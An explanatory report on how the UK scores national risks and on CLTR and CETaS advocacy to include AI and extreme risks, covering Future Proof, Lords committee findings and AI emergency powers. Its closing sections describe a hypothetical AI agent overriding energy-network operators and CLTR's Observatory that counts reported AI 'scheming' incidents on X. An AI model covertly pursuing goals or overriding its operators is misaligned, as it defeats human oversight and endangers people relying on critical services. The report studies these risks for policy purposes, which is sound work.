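# Think tank advocacy to bring AI and extreme risks into UK national risk planning

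## How the UK assesses national risks, and who presses it to change

The UK government keeps a scored list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, from floods and pandemics to terrorist attacks, and its departments use the list to decide what to prepare for. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is secret. Since 2008 the government has also published a version, the National Risk Register (NRR), for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026.

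Since 2021 a few organisations outside government have argued that this system leaves the UK badly prepared for the largest disasters, including ones that advanced AI might cause. Much of this advocacy has come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Much of their case concerns how officials choose, score and assign risks.

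### How a risk gets its score

Each risk is the responsibility of the department that deals with its subject day to day. Under this "lead government department model", the department must identify serious risks and make sure that response and recovery plans exist. The Cabinet Office set out this arrangement in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on its resilience strategy. It coordinates the system through its COBR Directorate, which it formed in 2025 by merging the long-term resilience and crisis response teams.

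Candidates for the list come from consultation with scientists, independent experts, practitioners, and officials across the UK and devolved governments. The owner of each risk then needs a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event after planners exclude highly unlikely variations. The scenario is meant to be severe enough to test the plans, but not so severe that the plans are impossible to write. For river flooding, it is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

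Once everyone had agreed the scenario, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge sent the department a spreadsheet to score it, according to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage.

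Impact covers seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. The department scores each from 0 to 5, and the scores combine into one overall figure. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the likelihood bands and some of the thresholds for harm:

| Score | Chance within the period | Impact label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
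|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, review and challenge the results. Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists separate panels for cyber attacks, natural hazards, economics and behavioural science, among others. The panels refine the evidence, point out uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent scores, but the department remains responsible for the assessment. Officials then plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact, and attach a confidence rating to both scores. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and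 eight linked scenarios. Since January 2025 the government has based the register on a rolling reassessment, so it can revise single entries when the evidence changes.

### An attack on a water company

The government added a cyber attack on water infrastructure to the register in 2026, after reported attacks on the sector. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker breaks into the systems that run a water company's physical equipment and releases destructive malware, so the company can no longer monitor or control that equipment. A large population suffers major disruption to its water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. The likelihood is 5–25% and the impact "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

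Muncaster also labels the likelihood "highly unlikely", which is correct even though the chance could be as high as one in four. In the standard vocabulary of UK intelligence analysts, the phrase covers exactly 5–25%. The same band scores 4 out of 5 on the register's scale, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls it "High" in the case of a pandemic. Every risk on the register is improbable, so a one-in-ten chance is high by comparison. The harm figures also fit the register's scale, on which a moderate score corresponds to 41–200 deaths and 81–400 casualties.

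The published scores may not be specific to water. To protect sensitive information, the government merges some risks into groups and plots only the group's average. The grid in the 2026 guide has a single entry for cyber attacks, at moderate impact and 5–25% likelihood, and Muncaster reports the same scores for attacks on data centres and on police systems. Three such different attacks are unlikely to have received identical scores, so the published figures are probably the group average. If so, the secret score for water could be higher or lower.

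The government scores the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of natural risks over five. A score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over that period. If the risk is constant over time, this is about 2.5–13% a year for a malicious risk and about 1–6% a year for a pandemic. The government uses one scale so that readers can compare risks like for like, but a malicious risk with a score of 4 is roughly two and a half times as frequent as a natural one with the same score.

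### Acute and chronic risks

All of this applies to acute risks, which the government defines as discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are standard examples, and the government also classes AI as chronic.

The 2020 register was the last to include both acute and chronic risks. The government then removed chronic risks from the NSRA, and later from the public register. In February 2024 officials noted on the web page of the UK Government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022), a foresight project, that they had paused the project and were building a new process for chronic risks. The January 2025 register listed 26 chronic risks, but the analysis behind the list was still secret. The government published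 a public version that July as *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), the first British risk assessment made specifically for the medium and long term.

The government gave two reasons for the split. First, emergency planners want a list of things they can respond to, while chronic risks usually call for a change of policy. Second, the government argued in the 2025 register that the usual scoring works less well for systemic and enduring risks. It makes little sense, for example, to ask for the probability that climate change will "occur" in the next five years. The government uses futures and systems thinking for such risks instead. This means working through how long-term trends might develop and affect one another.

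Officials treat the two lists as connected. The UK Government's 2026 guide requires the owner of every acute risk to give evidence of how chronic risks contribute to it. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. The classification still affects planning, because an acute risk gets its own worst-case scenario and a place on the grid that emergency planners work from, while a chronic risk is reflected there only through the acute events it makes worse.

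### What the method handles badly

The scenarios did not anticipate Covid-19, for example. Registers before 2023 based the pandemic scenario on a flu-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for flu would largely work for any disease that spreads easily through the air. The public inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Cabinet Office has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission, and in the current scenario an unknown pathogen causes illness in up to half the population.

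The government prepares for unexpected disasters by planning for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, rather than trying to list every possible disaster. This works well in many cases, since a hospital generator is as useful after a cyber attack as after a storm. It works less well if a new kind of event calls for a capability that nobody has built.

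Even familiar hazards can be hard to score. In January 2025 the government rated the impact of water infrastructure failure as minor, the lowest of five levels. Eighteen months later it rated the same risk catastrophic, the highest level, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services. If the score for a risk that engineers know this much about can move across the whole scale, the scores for unprecedented events deserve very little confidence.

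Two stages of the assessment obscure very unlikely events. Planners discard the most improbable versions of a risk when they write the scenario. They then score what remains on scales where the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit and the highest band for deaths has no upper limit. A chance of one in 600 therefore gets the same score as one in a million, and 1,500 deaths the same score as 1.5 million. The top band starts at 1,000 deaths, and each step on the scale is a fivefold increase, so nearly seven more steps would fit between that threshold and the entire UK population. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, enough to pass three of those steps.

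The grid can rank an event with fewer expected deaths above one with more. Suppose one event has a 20% chance of killing 1,500 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing a million. The expected deaths are 300 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so a planner who reads the grid in the ordinary way will prioritise the first.

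The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer on how the register accounts for climate tipping points, that it covers discrete events likely within two to five years. It includes longer trends only where they change the likelihood or impact of those events. A danger that will probably not arrive for eight years therefore does not fit naturally on the register, even if preparing for it would take all eight. Scores also focus on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad, which makes them a poor measure of a global catastrophe.

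The Cabinet Office, in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), calls the register a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. It was not designed to rank every threat to civilisation, and a flood scenario is probably more useful to a local emergency planner than a one-in-a-million catastrophe. But someone in government also has to think about the catastrophe, and outside critics doubt that anyone has that job.

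### CLTR and CETaS

CLTR works on almost exactly the disasters that the grid compresses. It defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, such as natural or AI-engineered pandemics, the gradual handover of important decisions to AI, and major accidents from the use of AI in critical infrastructure. It also counts nuclear war and extreme climate impacts as extreme risks, but does not currently focus on them.

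CLTR's founders thought that urgent political business crowded out slower and larger problems in government. They set up a small organisation in Whitehall to give officials practical proposals and, in its own phrase, "extra hands". So besides publishing reports and giving evidence to parliamentary committees, it has placed experts in government. It draws on academic work on global catastrophes, on risk management in private companies and on some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

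The academics involved came largely from two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Their researchers wrote much of the early material, including parts of *Future Proof*, the 2021 report that made CLTR well known. Jess Whittlestone, who later led CLTR's AI policy work, had previously worked at Cambridge.

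CLTR calls itself independent and non-partisan. It relies on philanthropic funding, including grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. This lets it criticise the Cabinet Office without risking a government contract, but does not make it neutral, since donors of this kind give because they already think extreme risks are neglected.

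CLTR started with extreme risks, whereas CETaS came to them through national security. The Alan Turing Institute launched CETaS in 2022 to study what new technologies mean for national security, and catastrophe is only one of its many topics. Its researchers publish policy reports, as CLTR's do, but they also take commissions from the state. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned its 2024 study of how analysts should present AI-assisted intelligence to senior decision-makers. Such commissions give CETaS a familiarity with the agencies that a donor-funded think tank would struggle to get.

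It also ties the centre more closely to the government it advises. The institute is legally an independent charity, but public research money pays for much of its core work. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told it to make defence and national security central to its mission and said its long-term funding might be reviewed. The new priority posed little threat to CETaS, which already worked on security, but the episode showed how much influence ministers have over the institute that houses it.

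## The case for rebuilding risk management around extreme risks

CLTR published its best-known report, *Future Proof*, in June 2021, as the UK was coming out of its third national lockdown. The lead authors were Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had written *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, and CLTR's two leaders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who had both worked in Whitehall. *Future Proof* argued that the pandemic had given the government a rare chance to prepare for much worse disasters, and that a great deal of progress would cost only tens of millions of pounds.

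They argue that the greatest threats to humanity as a whole came from nature until the first atomic bomb. Since then, people have been able to destroy themselves, and new technology keeps adding ways to do it. They call the present level of risk "unsustainably high". They also expected public concern after Covid-19 to fade, much as immunity fades after an infection. So they asked for action within twelve months, in time for the next spending review and the resilience and AI strategies that ministers had already promised. At least one minister was receptive. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said the government needed to "follow and understand" work like that of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*.

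Ord and colleagues count two kinds of disaster as extreme risks. A global catastrophic risk could cause great loss of life or value across the world, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide. An existential risk could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. A tenth of humanity was nearly 800 million people in 2021, so Covid-19 fell far short of either kind of disaster.

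Advocates put the cost of Covid-19 to the UK at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. The figure is the rise in the official forecast of that year's deficit, from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November, so it measures extra borrowing and leaves out the deaths. The recommendations with a stated cost come to about £50 million a year, after allowing for some double counting. The package would therefore pay for itself with only a small reduction in the yearly chance of another loss on that scale, about 0.017 percentage points, or one in 6,000. The advocates do not estimate how far their measures would reduce the risk.

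### The AI recommendations

The report concentrates on biosecurity and AI because climate change and nuclear weapons were already getting more attention from policymakers. It rates the government's focus on each subject as green (extensive), amber (limited) or red (almost none). AI and risk management both get amber, biosecurity amber to red, and research green to amber. These ratings are judgements that compare the subjects with one another.

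Three researchers contributed the AI section: Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, Markus Anderljung of Oxford and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. They worried about deliberate misuse, accidents in systems such as vehicles and power grids, and slower changes such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies. They cited a survey of scientists whose median forecast for human-level AI was 2040, and argued that such a system would be an extreme risk if its goals did not match human ones. They thought officials often talked about bias and transparency but spent very little on the wider range of dangers.

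They made five recommendations on AI, and the report's research chapter added two more, on computing power and on funding for AI safety research.

| Recommendation | Yearly cost | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | Experts measure what AI can do and how it affects society |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | Placements in Parliament and the civil service, and new specialist posts in departments |
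| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | none given | A British commitment, then an international agreement |
| Test computer and AI systems throughout their lifetime | £200,000 | Staff look for flaws and try to break in, from development to retirement |
| Redefine lethal autonomous weapons | none given | A definition closer to those of other governments |
| Provide computing power for research | £35 million | Free or subsidised access for work on AI safety and socially useful applications |
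| Fund more AI safety research | none given | Work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on checking that they will |

A companion working paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021), broke down the cost of many of the same measures by staff post. The money for tracking progress would pay for six experts. The testing budget would pay for two officials, which might be enough to set up a programme but not to test every important system in government.

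The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Critics objected that this demanded almost human-level intelligence, so no weapon in development would qualify. British diplomats could then discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations using a definition that excluded every weapon being built.

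The case for banning AI from nuclear command rests on the history of near misses and the argument that automation would make an accidental launch more likely without a matching benefit. The nuclear recommendation also calls for the UK to renounce cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including operations that only gather intelligence. Ord's working paper lists the AI ban as free because it is a change of policy, but giving up a source of intelligence on Russian or Chinese nuclear forces could be a serious strategic loss.

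Computing power costs about fifteen times as much as all the other AI measures with cost estimates combined. Many advances in machine learning required more computing power than universities could afford, so companies drew researchers away and steered work towards short-term aims. A public fund would let academics study safety and check commercial systems independently.

These measures would have helped officials understand AI and avoid some specific mistakes, but they did not amount to a plan for an AI emergency. For that, the authors relied on a general reform of how the government handles extreme risks.

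### What the authors thought was wrong

Ord and colleagues thought the UK identified risks fairly well by international standards. But they found that the NSRA tended to leave out future and improbable risks, and that its "reasonable worst-case scenario" had no clear definition. They also wanted it to assess vulnerability, meaning how well existing defences and crisis plans would cope. Planners had also paid too much attention to recent events. Ord notes that officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although there was ample evidence from the 1700s of the danger.

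Covid-19 was their main example. The 2017 register estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu could cause up to 100 deaths. The actual toll was more than 2,000 times higher, as the chair of a parliamentary committee pointed out in a House of Lords (2023) debate.

The pandemic supports some of these criticisms better than others. The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks for a decade, so it had not dismissed one as too improbable. Officials prepared for the wrong disease, and they also failed to act on what they already knew. They rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, found that the government had not put central lessons from the exercise into practice before Covid-19 arrived. That failure is a reason to have someone check whether departments are ready,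 and the critics' largest proposal would have created a post to do so.

### Three lines of defence

The proposal is based on a model that banks and other companies use. Managers who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate team oversees how the managers handle those risks, and independent auditors check both. Ord's working paper sets out who would do each job in government.

Departments would still own the risks, but they would gain eight new Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants each. The units would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, the electricity grid, research, risk management and international work. The AI unit would be based in the business department and cost £260,000 a year. It would have a head and two other officials, one to liaise with the centre of government and one to liaise with the rest of the department,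 leaving few people to do the technical work.

A Chief Risk Officer, with an office of ten staff, would oversee the departments. The officer could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the plan. The office would check whether departmental plans were good enough, train officials and assess vulnerabilities. It would cost about £1 million a year. Companies often have their chief risk officer report both to the chief executive and to an independent committee of the board. Ord copied this arrangement, so the officer would answer to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the chair of an oversight committee.

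The auditor would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, with 13 staff and a budget of about £1 million. It would make its own assessments, look for weaknesses in departmental plans and identify risks that no minister was clearly responsible for. Ord and colleagues wanted it to answer to Parliament and be funded by an endowment, so that ministers could not punish it with budget cuts. Its experts would need security clearance to see secret material.

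If a fault in widely used AI software could shut down part of the power grid, the AI unit and the grid unit would each see part of the problem. The Chief Risk Officer could make one minister responsible for a joint plan, and send the plan back if it was poor. The institute could test the plan and tell Parliament if nobody had fixed its weaknesses. Under the existing system, the Cabinet Office could encourage the departments to cooperate but not compel them.

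Ord estimated that the whole scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, which *Future Proof* rounds to £8.3 million. Of this, £4.12 million would pay for the three lines and £4.14 million would fund the officer's first projects. About £2.4 million of the project fund would go on AI tracking, expert recruitment and system testing. The table above already includes these measures, so adding the £8.3 million to its costs would count them twice.

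### The House of Lords committee

The Lords had set up a committee on risk planning in October 2020. It received 99 written submissions, including evidence from Ord and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord proposed almost the same plan to the committee, but with a Deputy National Security Adviser in place of the Chief Risk Officer. He added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in working for the new bodies. This made the plan easier to start, but it also meant that people who already worked on extreme risks might fund and staff the institute that judged whether the government took those risks seriously enough.

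Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, who wrote CSER's evidence, called it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on single hazards such as asteroids or new technologies. They preferred to ask which vital system a threat would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to stop it. This approach favours strengthening systems that many disasters would hit, such as power, food and public information. It fits poorly with Ord's first line, where most units cover a single hazard or sector, although Whittlestone contributed to both this evidence and *Future Proof*.

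The House of Lords committee reported in December 2021 and agreed with much of the diagnosis. It found the NSRA biased against unlikely, high-impact events and not rigorous enough to justify people's confidence in it. At the time, the assessment looked only two years ahead. The committee wanted five years, with a 15-year assessment for chronic, improbable and especially serious risks. It also wanted officials to score vulnerability, publish more of the assessment and consider several scenarios for a risk that could unfold in different ways. Like Ord and his colleagues, it blamed the Treasury's discount rate for discouraging preparation. At the standard 3.5% a year, a £1 billion loss 30 years away counts as only about £356 million today.

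The committee also recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer, but with a different role from the one Ord proposed. Ord's officer would manage the system and a separate institute would audit it. The Lords' officer would be mainly an auditor, heading an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience that would set standards and audit departments, while the Cabinet Office would still produce the NSRA. The Lords' version is simpler and keeps the officer further from ministers. Its weakness is that an auditor who exposes a bad plan cannot order anyone to improve it, so the committee relied on annual reports to Parliament, signed by ministers, to create pressure for improvement.

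The committee also defined extreme risk more broadly, to include national and regional disasters, and it put general resilience first. It wanted most planning to start from consequences that many emergencies share, with separate plans for a short list of very severe risks. Its position is closer to CSER's than to Ord's.

The committee was not wholly separate from the people it agreed with, which makes it harder to judge how much weight their agreement deserves. Two of its members, Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and Lord Browne, a visiting researcher there, had endorsed *Future Proof*. The committee also quoted Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, who had contributed to that report's biosecurity chapter. In a later debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe said that Rees had "fathered" the committee's report.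 But former chief scientific advisers and a former National Security Adviser, who had no such obvious connection, also criticised the risk system. The UK Government said in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) that it agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report.

### Objections

*Future Proof* repeats Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The breakdown in Ord's working paper gives one in ten for AI that does not share human goals, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Natural risks, the only ones with a long historical record, total one in 10,000. AI accounts for more than half of the overall risk. Lowering the AI figure to one in 1,000 and keeping the others gives an overall risk of about one in eleven.

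Ord told the House of Lords committee that his figures were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. The committee doubted that planners could put much confidence in likelihood scores where statistics are missing, since the uncertainty can exceed a factor of ten. It was criticising the government's scores, but the criticism applies at least as strongly to Ord's estimates. Millett answered that some rare events would do so much harm that a government cannot set them aside. Officials can also test for vulnerability without estimating probabilities, because they can look for weak points without knowing which hazard will strike.

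These replies work for cheap, general preparation, and the calculation for the £50 million package does not use the one in six figure. They work less well when officials have to choose between risks. A department that can afford either an AI team or another flood team needs some idea of how likely each disaster is, and Ord's numbers are too uncertain to settle the question.

Another worry is that preparing for distant catastrophes will draw effort away from present harm. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's joint committee on national security, endorsed *Future Proof* and called the cost of many of its proposals "a rounding error" in a spending review. She is right about the cost, and some of the AI measures would also help with present problems, since an official who understands the technology can deal with biased software as well as a future disaster. Avin and colleagues went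 further and argued that injustice makes catastrophes more likely and harder to manage, so a government need not choose between reducing injustice and preparing for catastrophes.

Senior people's attention, however, is scarcer than money. Ord gives the Chief Risk Officer responsibility for every kind of risk across government, but wants someone whose main motive is to counter extreme risks "rather than short-term emergencies". Such an officer might neglect emergencies like floods. Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, saw the opposite danger. They told the Lords committee that ministers have little to gain from preparing for a catastrophe that is unlikely to happen during their government's term, and may look wasteful if nothing happens. Their argument fits the record before Covid-19 better, and it suggests that extreme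 risks would usually get less attention than short-term emergencies.

The scheme could also duplicate work that departments already have a duty to do. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee that giving each risk to one lead department was sound in principle and the simplest way to make someone responsible. A special unit for extreme risks could blur that responsibility, because other officials might assume that the unit was dealing with the problem. To address this, Ord proposed placing the units fully inside their departments and keeping ministers accountable.

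The case for outside checks is stronger than the case for eight new units. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, told the committee that his team took a "carrot rather than stick" approach to departments, and nobody formally audited their plans. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, said the Department for Education had no specific policy for responding to a pandemic. An auditor could have found that gap without taking over the department's planning. Ord and colleagues suggested, as a lighter option, that the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, do the checking, though it would lack the institute's expertise in extreme risks.

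Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister who had endorsed *Future Proof*, told the committee that a resilience minister or ministry would never get enough money, because nobody at that level could make the Prime Minister and Chancellor pay for something that was not yet happening. He wanted an independent body with powers set in law, which would report every year on whether ministers had acted. A Chief Risk Officer on the £120,000 salary in Ord's budget would need money from the same Chancellor and would have less political standing than a minister.

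## What CETaS and CLTR have asked government to do about AI

In August 2023, three months before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, CETaS and CLTR published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a joint briefing paper for policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023). The paper called the UK "inadequately resilient" to the dangers of AI. Ministers were promising "pro-innovation" regulation at home while the Prime Minister talked about AI safety abroad. The paper attributed these diverging messages to a lack of agreement on how to describe and classify the risks.

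The joint paper groups AI risks by when they arise in a system's life, whereas the 2021 recommendations were a list of separate measures. During design, training and testing, developers may feed private data into a model, leave it open to theft or accidentally give it dangerous abilities. Immediate deployment, when people start to use the system, brings accidents, criminal misuse and cases where an organisation uses a commercial tool for decisions that tolerate far less error. For example, the kind of algorithm whose wrong guesses waste a little money in advertising could deny someone a benefit. Longer-term deployment covers changes that no single system causes, such as unemployment, entrenched discrimination or an arms race between states.

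CETaS and CLTR give government the same three goals at every stage: find out what is happening inside AI companies, promote good practice, and use incentives and law to make companies follow it. Each goal depends on the one before, because officials must understand a technology to judge what good practice is, and a regulator needs a written standard to enforce.

| Stage | Visibility | Good practice | Incentives and enforcement |
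|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Reports to government on new models; outside audits; contact with industry bodies | Guidelines on managing risk; design standards; training methods that protect privacy | A market for independent assurance; research funding; registration or licensing of developers |
| Immediate deployment | Shared records of incidents; rewards for people who find flaws | Checks before release and monitoring afterwards; public consultation | "Red lines" for uses of AI; export controls; legal liability |
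| Longer-term deployment | Data on lost jobs; tracking of global progress; surveys of public attitudes | Watermarks on AI content; freedom for companies to cooperate on safety; training for officials | Screening of foreign investment; public computing power; redistribution of AI profits |

The red lines would keep autonomous agents, which plan their own steps towards a goal, out of functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. Janjeva and colleagues also argue that some rules must apply to general-purpose models themselves before release, in addition to the rules for individual sectors. The same model can end up in hospitals, banks and power stations, and no regulator can predict every use.

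The paper condenses these 25 measures into nine main recommendations, but it does not cost them and deliberately avoids comparing the size of different risks. A minister who can afford only three of the 25 measures gets little help from a framework with no scores, even though the NSRA's scores for unprecedented events are unreliable.

### One risk at three stages

In the framework, for example, the risk of convincing falsehoods spreading starts in training, when a model may learn to deceive and persuade people. The joint paper recommends that developers share test results with the government and that outside auditors look for dangerous abilities before release, while the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back.

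Once an AI model is released, a political campaign or a hostile state can use it to produce propaganda. Janjeva and colleagues recommend monitoring after release, a shared record of incidents, and rewards for outside researchers who find ways to make the model misbehave. Legal liability would give the developer a financial reason to fix the problems these researchers find.

Over several years, the damage may no longer depend on any particular fake, because people may stop trusting genuine information too. This would weaken what the authors call epistemic security, a society's ability to make collective decisions from reliable information. To address this, they recommend watermarks on AI-generated content and software that detects AI authorship. Because information crosses borders easily, they suggest that the UK start by funding small pilot projects.

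The measures become weaker as the risk moves through the stages. An audit can stop a model before anyone uses it, while a watermark works only if whoever runs the model applies one, and a propagandist with a private copy has no reason to. But an auditor may find that a model can persuade people without being able to say whether that ability is dangerous, since a model that can persuade people to get vaccinated can probably also persuade them not to.

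### CETaS on misuse and over-trust

CETaS's own work focuses more on the people who use AI. For its December 2023 report on generative AI and national security, its researchers consulted more than 50 experts and examined how criminals and hostile states could misuse models that produce text, images and code. They also warned that well-meaning users could do serious harm by trusting the output too much. For example, an intelligence analyst who accepts an invented fact can mislead a minister. CETaS asked the government to evaluate whole systems, including the people and organisations around them, as well as the models.

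In April 2026 CETaS published a foresight report on AI progress that does not come from building larger models. Such progress makes regulation harder, because size is one of the few things about a model that regulators can measure easily. The joint paper had already warned against using a model's size or cost as a proxy for its abilities, since future models might learn more efficiently. If the government registered only the developers of the largest models, it could miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

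CLTR tends to start from the worst outcome and ask what the government would need to prevent or contain it, while CETaS starts from the decisions that officials, companies and criminals already make with AI. These approaches lead to different policies. Training and better testing can reduce over-trust in AI over several years, but they are of little use to a minister who has to stop a dangerous system immediately. The joint paper also offers little help in such an emergency, because nearly all its measures aim to prevent harm or learn from it afterwards.

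### Powers for an AI emergency

CLTR took up that problem in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published in September 2025. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, gives disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors as examples of the incidents CLTR's paper covers. CLTR asked for mandatory incident reporting and a national AI security strategy. It also asked for emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct them to act and restrict access to their models.

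Suppose several energy companies use the same AI agent to help run their networks, and the agent starts to override its operators. Engineers at each company assume they have a local fault. The developer may be the only organisation that can see the incidents are connected, and it has good commercial reasons to keep quiet while it investigates. Mandatory reporting would require the developer to tell the government.

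CLTR's Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) write in *Scheming in the wild* that the EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report serious incidents. They think an emergency response may need the information within hours or even minutes. But a very short deadline would produce many false alarms, so the government would need staff who could quickly tell a software bug from a national emergency.

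Officials would next have to find out how far the problem had spread. A power to obtain information would let them require the developer to hand over activity logs, test results and a list of customers using the affected version. They could then direct the company to withdraw a faulty update or send engineers to help the network operators. If the company refused or the repair failed, ministers could restrict access, first by cutting the agent off from energy networks and, in the worst case, by suspending the model across the country.

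Restricting access is the most forceful of these powers and the hardest to use well. A hospital may depend on the same model as the power company, so suspending access could cause a second emergency. Many leading developers are American, and a British order would be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in the UK. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, no order can recall the copies. The power would work best against a developer that has a British office and sells access to a model running on its own computers.

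A national strategy would set out in advance who gives these orders and who advises the people giving them. It could also require officials to rehearse and to act on what they learn, which they failed to do after the 2016 pandemic exercise. Without this preparation, new legal powers might only help ministers make bad decisions faster.

Two months before CLTR's September proposals, the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that failures in advanced models could spread across essential services, and that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the harm. It covers only loss of control, while CLTR's proposals also cover deliberate misuse of AI.

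### Governing loss of control

On 3 February 2026, CLTR published a paper on how the government can govern the risk of losing control of AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

Loss of control over AI is hard to assess with the government's scoring method. There may be no attacker whose intent officials can judge, and no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so they have no past cases to work from. Unlike with a flood or a burst pipe, the people in charge may not know they have an emergency if the AI system is hiding what it is doing.

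Governing the risk therefore depends on detecting it early and having a response for each level of severity. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a range of responses, from a meeting between officials and the developer to a whole-of-society response, including emergency powers, for incidents that threaten critical infrastructure or national security. Graduated responses would make ministers less likely to overreact to a false alarm, but only if somebody is watching for the early signs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that nobody was monitoring such incidents across all AI models, so CLTR built a prototype to do it.

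### The Loss of Control Observatory

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, funds the Observatory. The Observatory searches for "scheming", which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. It also counts behaviour that meets only half of that definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction, so an incident in its figures is not necessarily scheming in the full sense.

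A program searches the social network X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. It collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420.

A more capable model read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error if in doubt. To reach 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot for which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one. The researchers excluded laboratory experiments and merged posts about the same event. This left 698 incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected. Of these, 516 scored 5, one scored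 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and the model scored 0.77 with their combined view. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to measure rare mistakes, which matter here because the model read so many posts. If it wrongly accepted one in 500 of them, it would produce about 370 false reports, compared with the 895 it accepted before the researchers merged duplicates.

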